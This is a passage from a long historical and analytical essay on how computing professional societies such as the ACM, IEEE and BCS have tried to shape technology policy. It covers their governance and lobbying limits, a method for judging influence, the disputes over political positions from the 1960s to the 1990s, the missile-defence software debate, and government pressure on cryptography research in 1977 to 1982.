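# Computing Professional Societies and Technology Policy: What Their Statements, Codes and Standards Have Changed

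## What computing societies are and how to judge their influence

A computing professional society is an organization whose members are individual practitioners and researchers in computing. Such societies get most of their money from publishing journals, running conferences and giving awards. Since the 1960s the larger ones have also taken part in public decisions about technology. They have written to legislators about encryption, voting machines, privacy and copyright, drafted codes of ethics and technical standards, argued over whether the state should license software engineers, and published principles for artificial intelligence. It is hard to establish whether any of this changed a law, a product or a professional habit, because a society is rarely the only group asking for a change and governments seldom record whose arguments persuaded them.

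### The ACM, the IEEE and the BCS

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international society founded in 1947, with its headquarters in New York. It had 103,009 members in the 2025 financial year, more than half of them outside the United States, according to *New role* by its secretary/treasurer, Tom Crick (2026). In the year to June 2024 it took in $88.3 million, about 85 per cent of it from "program services", a tax category that includes conferences and publications, according to *Association For Computing Machinery Inc*, ProPublica's digest of the society's tax returns. The society's leaders wrote in *The ACM's Reserves Enable Its Mission* (2024), in Communications of the ACM, that members' dues add nothing to the annual surplus, while conferences have supplied as much as half of it.

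Professional members elect the ACM's officers and part of its governing Council, but they do not vote on its policy statements to governments. A Technology Policy Council coordinates that work worldwide, and the United States and Europe each have their own committee. The American one is the US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC), formerly USACM. Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee drafts a statement, the wider committee comments on it, and an Executive Committee and the ACM's management give final approval. The Executive Committee consists of a chair, a vice chair, the previous chair and two members-at-large, with the ACM's president and senior staff as ex officio members. The president appoints the chair and vice chair, who then choose the members-at-large. A USTPC statement therefore reflects the judgement of a few volunteer specialists,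 with the staff's consent, and not a poll of the ACM's 103,009 members.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was formed in 1963 by the merger of two American engineering bodies and covers power, communications and control as well as computing. The IEEE (2025) announced in December 2025 that its membership had passed 500,000 for the first time. Impala's *INSTITUTE OF ELECTRICAL AND ELECTRONICS ENGINEERS INC*, an aggregator's summary of its accounts, lists 2024 revenue of $714.1 million, which is about eight times the ACM's. The IEEE's Computer Society serves computing specialists, and a separate unit, IEEE-USA, deals with American public policy. The topics in IEEE-USA's *Priority Issues* (2025) include AI regulation, export controls, nuclear power and work visas. IEEE-USA's position statements usually carry a notice that they do not necessarily reflect the views of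 the IEEE or its other units, so a report that "the IEEE" wants something may refer to IEEE-USA, a standards working group or the whole institute.

The British Computer Society, now called BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, dates from 1957 and holds a Royal Charter, a grant from the Crown that sets out its purposes. BCS's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) reports 69,691 members on 31 August 2025, 13,447 of them students, and income of £21.9 million for the year. A trading subsidiary earned £12.6 million of that, more than half of it from assessing apprentices. A board of trustees governs the society, and an Influence Board oversees its position statements and policy plans.

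Other societies do similar work but are smaller or more specialised. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), founded in 1979, is a scientific society for AI researchers. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, founded in 1969, is Germany's society for computer scientists. The Australian Computer Society also accredits degrees and assesses migrants' skills.

All of these societies differ from trade associations in who can join. According to the IEEE, only individuals can be members; an employer can subscribe to its publications but cannot vote or hold office. A trade association's members are firms, which pay it to look after their business interests. The consulting company Accenture, for instance, paid the Information Technology Industry Council $250,000 in dues in its 2024 financial year, and 18 per cent of that went on lobbying, according to Accenture's *Fiscal Year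 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships*. At a campaign group such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the board and staff choose positions that serve its cause. A national academy, such as the US National Academy of Sciences or Britain's Royal Society, elects its members for distinction, and governments commission advice from it. A professional society can claim to speak from a broad base of working knowledge, but it has no standing role as a government adviser, and its members joined for the journals and conferences, so they may not agree about politics.

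### Instruments

The most common instrument is the policy statement, a position on a public question that a society or its committee approves under its own rules and issues in its own name. Societies apply these positions to particular decisions in letters to legislators and comments on agencies' proposed rules. A society's representative may also testify before a legislative committee, usually at the committee's invitation. The witness is often a professor with their own reputation, so it is hard to tell how much weight the society's name added. A society that is not a party to a court case can file an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief to explain the technology to the judges, who sometimes cite the brief.

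In *Policy Forum*, a talk to computing researchers, USACM's co-chair, Spafford (2000), described the committee's methods as white papers, letters, coordination with others and "supplying experts to advise/testify". The committee "almost never" took positions on specific bills. Spafford also listed objections to UCITA, a model state law on software contracts, including that it let vendors escape liability and prevented reverse-engineering. A committee can oppose a measure while describing its work as education, and the distinction between opposing and educating matters for tax as well as tone.

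Societies also convene expert panels to write reports, and they lend members to government panels. IEEE-USA places engineers as fellows in Congress and the State Department, where they may shape a draft without leaving a public statement for historians to find.

A technical standard is an agreed written specification for checking a product or process. The IEEE's best-known standard, 802.11, underlies Wi-Fi. Individual members vote on IEEE standards, except in some projects where companies vote, and in those the society more closely resembles a trade association. Standards can take effect without legislation, since manufacturers adopt them so that their products work together. They can also enter law when a statute or regulation refers to them, and in 1995 Congress directed federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical.

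Codes of ethics and individual qualifications, such as the BCS's Chartered IT Professional status, apply to practitioners. They matter to policy mainly when an employer, a court or a regulator attaches consequences to them.

### Limits on what a society can do

The ACM and the IEEE are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code, which forbids them to support or oppose candidates for office and allows lobbying only if it is not a "substantial part" of what they do. Because "substantial" is vague, a charity may choose a spending test instead, under section 501(h). Charities that choose this test complete a separate part of the IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2024). The test lets a charity spend on lobbying up to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 it spends on its exempt purposes, plus smaller percentages of further spending, to a maximum of $1 million a year. A charity reaches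 that maximum when its spending on those purposes is $17 million. The ACM spent $87.9 million in the year to June 2024, so the maximum would be little more than 1 per cent of its spending.

The legal definition of lobbying is narrower than the everyday one. It concerns legislation, so it excludes comments on an agency's rule and briefs to a court. It also excludes nonpartisan analysis that sets out the facts fully and fairly, and technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing. This explains how the ACM could run a policy committee in Washington and still answer "No" to the question about lobbying on its return for that year, as Siviq's *Association for Computing Machinery Inc* shows. Charities may legally lobby within limits, and IEEE-USA does so on a small scale. Congress.wiki's *IEEE-USA* counts $100,000 across three lobbying disclosures, on skilled immigration,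 standards and intellectual property. A society cannot offer a politician campaign money or an endorsement, so it has little to offer besides expertise.

Internal approval takes time because a subcommittee has to agree on a draft, colleagues comment, and officers and managers sign off. A bill can change several times meanwhile. Approval also tends to remove anything a minority of members would resent. Few members, though, take part in governing. BCS's *2026 AGM results* (2026) records a vote of 3,019 to 64 on appointing the auditors, a turnout of about 6 per cent even if only fellows and full members could vote. The ACM requires ballots from only 10 per cent of eligible voters to change its constitution. Officers who speak for such a membership have a weak mandate, and a determined faction can dispute it.

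An international membership makes the problem worse, because complying with one government can anger members in other countries. The IEEE is an American legal entity with members in more than 160 countries. In May 2019, after the US government restricted trade with the Chinese company Huawei, the IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese researchers protested, and the IEEE lifted the bar within days after receiving clarification from the Commerce Department.

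It also matters who employs a society's experts. USACM described itself as an "honest broker" free from "the influence of vested interests". Clarkson University's *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019) lists ten members of the ACM's new Technology Policy Council, eight from universities and the other two from Google and Intel. Excluding industry employees would deprive a society of much of its knowledge of how systems work in practice, but including them gives readers of a statement on, say, platform liability reason to ask who drafted it. Funding raises a similar doubt. Industry pays for some of the ACM's awards, and the BCS lists unexpected changes in government policy among the main risks to its income, which gives it a stake in some of the decisions on which it advises.

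### Telling influence from coincidence

Judging whether a society made a difference takes four steps, and each is harder to pass than the one before.

1. **Notice.** Did the people making the decision know what the society had said?
2. **Adoption.** Did they do what it asked, in whole or in part?
3. **Route.** Can anyone trace a path from the society's action to the decision?
4. **Difference.** Would the outcome have been otherwise without the society?

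Notice is the easiest kind of influence to document and to exaggerate. In the introduction to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the Australian Computer Society called 2024–25 the year it rebuilt a "strong voice" for the country's technology profession. That is the society's opinion of its own advocacy, and showing that anyone had listened would take a minister's diary or an official's reply. The test for adoption is to compare the society's request with the final text, including in cases where it asked for something not to happen. Showing the route by which a society had influence takes stronger evidence, such as a clause that repeats its wording, a ruling that cites its brief, or a legislative aide's account of who first raised the point.

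The fourth step concerns counterfactual influence, the difference a society made compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and political scientists who study lobbying have never found a fully satisfactory way to solve this problem. Andreas Dür's *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) compares three methods. Researchers can trace the process of a single decision, but they struggle to rule out rival causes with process tracing. They can ask participants who had influence, but participants misremember or have reasons to exaggerate. They can also measure how close the outcome came to what each group wanted, but a close match may be due to luck or other people's work. Dür advised combining the methods because their faults differ.

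Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, show why a match between what a group wanted and what happened is poor evidence of influence. They followed 98 issues on which Washington lobbyists were working. After four years, policy had not changed on roughly 60 per cent of them, and the side with more money won only slightly more often than the other. Groups that opposed change were therefore likely to get what they wanted whether or not their lobbying had any effect. A society that opposed every computing bill would usually appear successful, because most bills fail anyway. A change that a society asked for and got is better evidence of influence, though still not conclusive.

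The evidence societies most often have is timing, which proves little. Suppose, as an invented case, that a society writes to the chair of a legislative committee on Monday, asking the committee to delete a clause that would outlaw a common method of security testing. On Friday the committee deletes it. The society has adoption, and probably notice. But if two software companies had telephoned the week before, and the chair's staff had drafted the deletion that Thursday, the letter changed nothing. Or suppose an aide who wanted the clause gone had asked the society to write so that the chair could show the letter to colleagues. Then the letter has a route to the decision and may have helped, but the initiative came from the aide.

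Suppose that committees drop a clause like this eight times in ten when companies object to it, and nine times in ten when a society also sends a letter. Suppose too that a letter never causes a committee to keep a clause it would otherwise have dropped. If a society sends letters about ten such clauses, on average nine will be dropped, but eight of those would have been dropped anyway. A society that claims credit for all nine overstates its effect ninefold. The letters were still worth sending, since they stopped one harmful clause and took only some volunteers' evenings.

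Better evidence can change those odds. If the aide's files show that nobody had noticed the clause's effect on security testing until the letter arrived, the clause is much less likely to have been dropped anyway. A society's influence is therefore easiest to show when it corrects a technical mistake, because it may be the only party that has spotted the error and has no product to sell. Influence is hardest to show with joint letters. The USTPC and IEEE-USA both work in coalitions, and when twenty organisations sign a letter, a researcher who can show that the letter mattered will usually still be unable to show that any one signature did.

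## The dispute over taking political positions, 1965 to 1992

Members of the ACM argued about its public role long before it had a policy committee. Edmund Berkeley, a founder and the first secretary, wanted the society to consider how people used computers. *ACM Research Materials* (Tracy and Misa, 2009) lists 1959 records of a Working Group on Socially Desirable Applications of Computers among his papers. The ACM adopted guidelines on professional conduct in 1966, but these dealt with how members behaved at work. They did not settle what the society itself might say, a question the Vietnam War made urgent.

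### The anti-war petition

In 1969 a group of anti-war programmers, formed in New York, petitioned the ACM to adopt three positions as national policy. According to the petition's text in *Mainframe, Interrupted* (Kagan, 2019), they wanted the society to oppose the war, together with American military presence and subversion abroad; discrimination in the computer field; and "mass data banks which pose a threat to our privacy". The group first called itself Computer Professionals for Peace. In October 1970 it replaced "Professionals" with "People" because members felt the old name "smacked of elitism", according to the newsletter extracts in *Computer People for Peace*.

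The group was small compared with the ACM, which had about 35,000 members by 1977. The Outline's *Remembering the '70s activist group that tried to save us* puts the group's membership at about 200. Collective Action in Tech, a database of protests by technology workers, records 320 signatures that the group's New York members collected on petitions against the military's use of technology.

The campaign led to a vote, and the ACM did not adopt an anti-war position. Neither the database entry nor the recollections that Joan Greenbaum, a member of the group's steering committee, gave to Kagan include the wording of the question or the count, so they do not show whether the majority supported the war, disliked this text or objected to any political statement. The petition made partial agreement difficult because it tied data banks and hiring in the industry, about which a programmer could claim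 some professional knowledge, to a condemnation of American foreign policy. ACM's *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery* still let members petition to put a "question of importance", including one about the society's public position, to a vote of the whole membership.

The activists also used ACM conventions to reach other programmers. Greenbaum remembered that most people there were "dumbfounded", though some quietly asked for leaflets and joined the mailing list. At one convention the group raised bail money for Clark Squire, a programmer whom the New York police had arrested with other Black Panthers, but the judge refused to release him. Other members objected to the ACM's choice of Chicago for its 1971 conference because police had beaten demonstrators there during the Democratic convention of 1968. They announced a counter-conference in Boulder, Colorado, on the same days.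 In their statement of purpose, they argued that professionals must accept responsibility for even the indirect and remote consequences of their work. They had no plans for a rival society, and many of them held responsible posts in the ACM.

Some of this argument gained a permanent forum in SIGCAS, the ACM's special interest group on computers and society, a specialist section with its own officers and newsletter. *SIGCAS in the early days* (2016), a history published in that newsletter, credits the group with a leading part in influencing the ACM's stance on social issues, including Vietnam, the women's movement and the human rights of Soviet computer scientists. The newsletter's contents in the late 1970s were less heated and included articles on privacy law, copyright, the flow of data between Canada and the United States, and ways of holding computing socially accountable. Such a group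 let members discuss contested questions without committing the ACM to an answer.

### Sammet, Grosch and the case for each side

Jean Sammet, a programming-language specialist at IBM, was the ACM's president from 1974 to 1976. Her monthly letter to members in May 1975 set out guidelines for "deeply political/social issues", according to the list of her letters in Communications of the ACM's *Jean E. Sammet*. Peter Denning, a computer scientist who became president a few years later, described the two camps in an interview for the society's seventy-fifth anniversary, *Peter J. Denning, ACM President 1980* (2022). He said Sammet led those who wanted the ACM to be strictly scientific, within its charter, while Herb Grosch, another veteran of the early computer industry, led those who wanted it to be active on human rights.

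Sammet's side had a good case. Someone who joins a society for its journals has not authorised its officers to speak about a war. If they do so anyway, members who disagree must either give up the journals and professional contacts or keep lending their names and dues to a cause they oppose. Politically active members lose little when a society stays neutral, because they can join a campaign. Neutrality also protects the society's credibility on technical questions, because officials value its advice most when they know it does not come from their political opponents.

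Some opponents of the war also held this view. About 1,800 people attended the American Historical Association's business meeting on 28 December 1969, according to its minutes, and the historian Howard Zinn and other radicals pressed the association to condemn the war. John Fairbank and Eugene Genovese, who both opposed the war, argued that the association should stay neutral. The ACM had a further reason for caution, because it was short of money and could not easily afford to lose members over a quarrel. Denning recalled that it sometimes could not meet its payroll, and that in 1971 its Council seized the special interest groups' accumulated surpluses to pay urgent bills.

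Grosch's side could answer that silence was not neutral. The military paid for much of the computer science research in American universities, so a society that said nothing about military work left in place an arrangement that benefited many of its members. Telling members to act as individuals also left them to take the risks alone. Greenbaum recalled that a recruiter told her the FBI was after her, and that she changed her name and appearance to find work. An institution is harder to intimidate and can do things individuals cannot, such as refuse to hold a conference.

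The ACM took a political position under Grosch, its president from 1976 to 1978. In October 1977, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Science Group Cuts Relations with USSR*, he wrote to the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences about the persecution of colleagues, in particular Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist and dissident whom the Soviet authorities had arrested that year. He said the ACM would not cooperate with or co-sponsor scientific meetings in the Soviet Union "until the climate of intellectual freedom clearly improves". The executive committee unanimously affirmed the letter.

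That unanimity is striking in so divided a society. The victims were computer scientists, and the sanction concerned scientific meetings, which the ACM's charter plainly covered, so Sammet's camp could support the letter without conceding that the society should take positions on foreign policy. No one can show that the letter had much effect on Moscow. A Soviet court convicted Shcharansky in 1978, and he remained in prison until a prisoner exchange in 1986. But the ACM controlled its own conferences, so it could carry out its threat without persuading anyone else, and it did.

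The rivalry between the camps had by then become personal. For the 1976 election the nominating committee put forward Denning and Carl Hammer, and Grosch, angry at his exclusion, ran by petition. Sammet and others pressed Denning to withdraw so that the votes against Grosch would go to Hammer. Denning refused, with Hammer's support, because he thought withdrawing would set a bad precedent. Denning and Hammer split the vote against Grosch, who won with less than a majority. His victory is therefore weak evidence that most members wanted a politically active ACM. In 1978 the society had a Committee on Member Attitudes to Non-Technical Activities, which suggests that it wanted to know more about members' views.

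### Denning's rule

Denning won the vice-presidency by petition in 1978 and then the presidency, serving from 1980 to 1982. He took a position between the camps, holding that the ACM should enter a public question only when its knowledge of computing gave it something valuable to offer. This rule excluded a resolution on Vietnam but allowed, for example, a paper on whether a proposed control on research would work.

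Under this rule the ACM produced white papers on four subjects. One described the "seed corn" problem, in which industry hired away the university staff who would have trained the next generation of systems researchers. Two others covered standards for experimental computer science and the value of CSNET, a proposed network linking computer science departments. The fourth opposed proposals to restrict public research on cryptography, a 1981 dissent covered in the next section. Denning also wrote 24 monthly essays on public issues in computing, and he credited this work with getting the Council to debate matters beyond its own procedures. Council members still moved twice during his term to censure a colleague, but both motions failed.

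This list shows a weakness in the rule. Three of the four papers concerned the staffing, standing or equipment of university computer science, subjects on which academic members had both expertise and a stake. The National Science Foundation did fund CSNET in 1981, but Denning was one of the network's founders, and its organisers were making their own case to the foundation. The white paper may have helped, but its effect is almost impossible to separate from that of the organisers' proposal.

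The rule also left officers to decide where expertise ended. In 1984 computer scientists issued a public statement on the reliability of computer systems, when official studies were warning of society's growing dependence on them. Kennedy (2025), in *The Boundaries of Responsibility*, reads the statement as a rejection of calls since Vietnam for bodies such as the ACM to speak out against military uses of computing. Yet President Reagan's plan for missile defence had already made the reliability of a weapon's software a political matter as well as a technical one.

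### Willis Ware and the Privacy Act

While the ACM argued about procedure, Willis Ware, a senior computer engineer at the RAND Corporation, helped to write the principles behind a federal statute. RAND was a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. In 1961 Ware had become the first president of the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella body that included the ACM and whose conferences supplied much of the ACM's income. In 1972 Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, set up an advisory committee on automated personal data systems, and Ware became its chairman.

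The committee's report, *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, came out in July 1973. It proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles:

- No organisation should keep a personal data system whose very existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how it is used.
- People must be able to stop information collected for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
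- People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- Any organisation that keeps or uses such records must make sure that they are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

Congress passed the Privacy Act at the end of 1974. The act requires federal agencies to publish notices of their record systems, let people see and correct their own records, and obtain consent before disclosing them, subject to exceptions. One broad exception allows disclosure for any "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which an agency collected the information. Ware's committee had wanted its code to bind private organisations as well, but Congress left most of them out. It instead created a commission to study the private sector, and Ware became its vice-chairman.

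The committee did well on the four-step test. Congress knew of its report and adopted most of its principles for federal agencies, and the report's influence is visible in the structure of the statute. The fourth step is less certain, because Senator Sam Ervin had been holding hearings on government data banks since 1971 and the Watergate scandal had made abuse of government files a national issue. Congress would probably have passed some privacy law without Ware, but that law would have been less likely to take this form.

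Another computing group, Computer People for Peace, had made similar demands in a 1972 statement to Congress, quoted by The Outline. It called for periodic notices telling people what any data bank held about them, the power to alter or destroy that data, and a ban on transfers between agencies. It also told Congress that programmers could not design data banks with the protection the public needed. Its demands went further than the act, and the resemblance is little evidence that the group influenced the act, since lawyers, legislators and Ware's committee were all working on the same problem.

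Ware's society posts probably gave him a reputation and a place to speak. At an AFIPS conference in 1967, several years before the committee existed, he led a session on security and privacy in computer systems. But he had also chaired a Pentagon task force on computer security, which reported in 1970, and that experience would have recommended him to a Cabinet secretary even if he had never held office in a society. No society had to approve his committee's report, so it avoided the objections that the ACM's factions would have raised.

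### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Some computer scientists who wanted collective action founded a new organisation, which began in 1981 as a mailing list about nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Severo Ornstein, one of its founders, had worked on a computerised air-defence system for the US military. In 1982 the group took the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), after Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose doctors had used their professional standing to oppose nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reconstructs CPSR's first decade from archives at Stanford and the Charles Babbage Institute and from interviews with seven of its leading figures.

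CPSR's members disagreed at first about how to argue. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist and another early leader, asked whether they should call military computing wrong or merely unworkable. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, favoured technical arguments about the limits of computers. This approach resembled Denning's rule, but CPSR also openly opposed the arms race. When it registered as a non-profit organisation in 1983, its guidelines defined its work as education and ruled out lobbying for specific legislation. Most of the profession avoided CPSR. A major computing conference refused it a booth, and some members lost opportunities in a field that depended on military grants.

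In March 1983 Reagan announced research towards a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Sensors and weapons, many of them in space, would detect a launch, track thousands of warheads and decoys, and shoot the warheads down. This had to happen within minutes, so computers would have to make most of the decisions.

CPSR objected that nobody could have good reason to trust the software. Large new programs always contain errors, and engineers find and fix most of them after the program fails in use. Engineers could not debug a missile defence this way, because its first full test would be a nuclear war, which would leave no time for repairs. Simulated attacks would include only what the designers had thought of, whereas a real attacker would look for what they had missed. The objection required only that the government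 could never know whether the system would work, not that it would certainly fail.

David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria, made the most careful version of the argument. He was not a pacifist, did not share all of CPSR's objections to military work, and had advised the armed forces for years. In 1985 he resigned from the programme's advisory panel on computing and explained why in a set of short essays. One dealt with the mathematics of testing. An engineer who loads a bridge with ten tonnes and then with twenty can infer how it will behave at fifteen, because physical structures usually respond smoothly to small changes. Software does not, since changing a single digit of input can send a program down a path that nobody has ever run, so a million successful tests may reveal little about the next case. In his resignation letter Parnas also described "the dollar figures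 dazzling everyone" at the panel's first sittings. CPSR circulated the essays, and the ACM's magazine reprinted them that December, though the ACM did not endorse the argument.

Supporters of the programme had serious answers to the reliability argument. The remaining members of the panel reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the designers gave up central control and let many stations fight semi-independently, so that an error in one would not disable the rest. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's largest operating system, told a Senate hearing that he saw no reason why engineers could not build the software. Others argued that even an imperfect defence would help to deter war by making an attacker less confident. This was a more modest goal than Reagan's. He had spoken of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which requires a shield that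 a country can stake its existence on. The reliability argument is strongest against that promise and much weaker against a partial defence that supplements a nuclear deterrent.

### The fate of missile defence

The government never built the shield. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed the plan to protection against limited strikes, and in 1993 the Clinton administration replaced the Strategic Defense Initiative with a successor that had more modest aims. An opponent of the programme might count this as a victory, so it is a good case on which to use the four-step test.

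Parnas's resignation was national news, and Senate hearings took up the software question. The critics left their strongest mark on the official record in a 1988 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. The office's analysts judged that there was a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. This was close to CPSR's own position, although the office had no part in the peace movement.

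CPSR wanted the government not to develop the missile shield at all, but by Finn and DuPont's account the programme cost $22 billion over eight years. Congress regularly gave it less than the president requested but did not stop the work. The link between the software argument and the retreat of the 1990s is also weak. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, ending the threat that the shield was meant to counter. Physicists had shown that the most ambitious weapons needed many more years of research, and early estimates of the cost of a full system had run from $400 billion to $800 billion. Any of these could have ended the plan alone, so the software critics probably made no difference to its final fate. They may have helped to discredit the promise of a perfect shield some years earlier, and the 1988 study is reasonable evidence for this smaller effect.

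CPSR has a better claim to influence in a smaller dispute than anyone has over missile defence. In the late 1980s the FBI planned to upgrade its national crime database, the National Crime Information Center. CPSR reviewed the proposal, warned of false matches and threats to privacy, and testified before a House subcommittee. The FBI kept the database but dropped a feature CPSR had criticised, which would have let it track the movements of people who had not been charged with a crime. Eric Roberts, then CPSR's president, wrote in 1991 that the group's report had received public credit for the decision, though this is CPSR's own account.

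### From technical argument to lobbying

The end of the Cold War left CPSR short of money and purpose. It had 3,100 members in 21 chapters in 1988–89, but only 2,100 members by 1991. In 1990 the newly founded Electronic Frontier Foundation gave CPSR $275,000, the largest donation in CPSR's history, for work on civil liberties online. Finn and DuPont judge that the grant probably saved CPSR from financial collapse. Its Washington office, under the lawyer Marc Rotenberg, was soon lobbying officials directly.

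Founding members objected to CPSR's civil liberties work on grounds similar to Denning's. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, complained in 1991 that lawyers were producing most of this work and that their arguments were legal and social. He did not think his own knowledge as a computer professional was very relevant to it. Ornstein agreed that CPSR's expertise did not qualify it to comment on most of these questions. Suchman wondered whether the organisation was developing or drifting.

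Finn and DuPont conclude that lobbying made CPSR more effective politically but weakened the sense of shared professional duty that had brought its members together. The finding about professional duty rests on the members' own letters and is persuasive. The claim about political effectiveness needs more caution, because much of the evidence comes from CPSR's records and shows access more often than results. For example, they count it as a success that Rotenberg handed Vice President Al Gore a CPSR report on the national information network, but this shows only that Gore received it. A stronger example is an earlier campaign over SEMATECH, a semiconductor research consortium partly funded by the Pentagon. CPSR led the lobbying that obliged SEMATECH to consult environmental groups and trade unions.

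A 1980s article in Communications of the ACM reported that many computing people thought public education was no longer enough and wanted the ACM, too, to take a more active role in government and legislation, on issues including missile defence. In the early 1990s the ACM set up USACM. CPSR's members meanwhile continued its civil liberties work in new organisations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which CPSR helped to launch in 1994 with Rotenberg as its head. In 1999 the ACM took over managing Computers, Freedom and Privacy, a conference CPSR had started in 1991.

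## Government pressure on cryptography research, 1977 to 1982

The ACM's white paper on cryptography came late in a dispute that began in the IEEE. In November 1976 an IEEE journal published "New Directions in Cryptography" by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University. They proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient has made public, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. This would let two strangers communicate in secret without first meeting to agree on a key. Businesses would need that ability once they dealt with one another by computer.

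The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, feared that if academic cryptography research was published, foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break and methods resembling those in America's own equipment would appear in print, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The agency was also unused to competition. Only governments had been able to marshal the resources for serious work on codes, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a declassified internal NSA history. Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material, but the NSA still regarded their technique as classified.

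### Meyer's letter to the IEEE

In July 1977 an IEEE member named Joseph Meyer wrote to E. K. Gannett, secretary of the institute's publications board. He complained that IEEE groups were "publishing and exporting" articles on encryption, a field he said was covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These rules required a State Department licence to export listed munitions, which included cryptographic devices, or unpublished technical data about them. Meyer said the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution under the laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. He did not name Hellman but listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. Meyer gave only his home address, but two reporters at the journal Science discovered that he worked for the NSA.

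The legal threat was weak but had some basis in the ITAR, which treated disclosing technical data to a foreigner at an American symposium as an export. Published material was exempt, but a footnote made anyone who wanted to publish responsible for obtaining any necessary approval. A Commerce Department contractor later noted that publishing data might break the rules even though the data was free of control once in print.

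The IEEE's staff replied that its publications were exempt and that authors were responsible for getting any clearance they needed. The staff later suggested that authors in doubt ask the State Department for a ruling. This advice protected the institute better than it protected authors. The State Department relied on the NSA for technical judgements about cryptography, so an author who asked for a ruling would in effect have been asking the NSA for permission to publish.

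The Senate intelligence committee concluded in April 1978 that Meyer had written solely as an IEEE member and that no NSA official had prompted him. The finding is plausible, but others at the agency held similar views. In April 1977 two NSA officials had told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. When the foundation's staff replied that no such directive covered research, the officials said that "they would have to get a law passed".

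### The Cornell symposium

The IEEE went ahead with its International Symposium on Information Theory at Cornell University that October. Hellman was due to appear there with two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. He had asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. He then asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether they could safely speak. In his memorandum to Schwartz, Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but argued that computers had since created a commercial need for encryption.

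Schwartz gave his opinion three days before the symposium. He thought publication was lawful, because neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act covered unclassified research on codes. He thought the government might try to use the Arms Export Control Act, but that a prosecution could fail on First Amendment grounds. Hellman recalled Schwartz telling him that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

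Schwartz advised against letting the students speak. They were not Stanford employees, so the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long case would be harder on a doctoral student than on a professor with tenure. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October Hellman gave their papers while they stood beside him in silence. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, he recalled asking the audience to treat his words as the students' own. The government took no action.

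The ACM also published work of this kind after the letter. In February 1978, Communications of the ACM printed the full paper on RSA, a practical public-key system named after the initials of its inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Scientific American had described the system in August 1977, and 7,000 readers wrote to request the technical report.

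### From secrecy orders to a study group

The NSA had firmer legal power over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. The following April the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, ordered Davida to keep the invention secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. After protests and wide press coverage, the office withdrew the order in June. A similar order against a group in Seattle, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler, lasted until October.

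Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director the same month as Meyer's letter, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error and then had a board of senior staff review all such requests. In October 1978 he gave Science the first press interview by an NSA director and asked for a "dialogue" with academics. He also indicated that the agency would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government treat information about nuclear weapons as secret even when a private citizen has worked it out independently. According to the agency's declassified history, quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, Inman's bill for such powers was "dead on arrival". The agency then had to rely on voluntary restraint by researchers.

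The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, responded to Inman's call by setting up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. The group first met in March 1980. Its members included representatives of the ACM, the IEEE, the IEEE's Computer Society, the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, along with an official of the university professors' association and the NSA's general counsel. Davida represented the Computer Society. Werner Baum, who had been Davida's chancellor at the time of the secrecy order, co-chaired the group with Ira Michael Heyman, a law professor about to become chancellor at Berkeley.

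None of the members sought a security clearance, so they could not examine the NSA's evidence of harm. The agency's lawyer suggested that they accept on faith that publication could sometimes endanger the country. In May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, meaning government control before publication, while leaving open whether to recommend one. They had not seen a May 1978 Justice Department opinion that would have strengthened the researchers' position. In it, the department's lawyers advised the White House that the ITAR was unconstitutional where it imposed prior restraint on privately developed cryptographic ideas, though a narrower review with proper safeguards might be lawful. The House committee complained that the group's public members still lacked this opinion in mid-September.

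### How voluntary review worked

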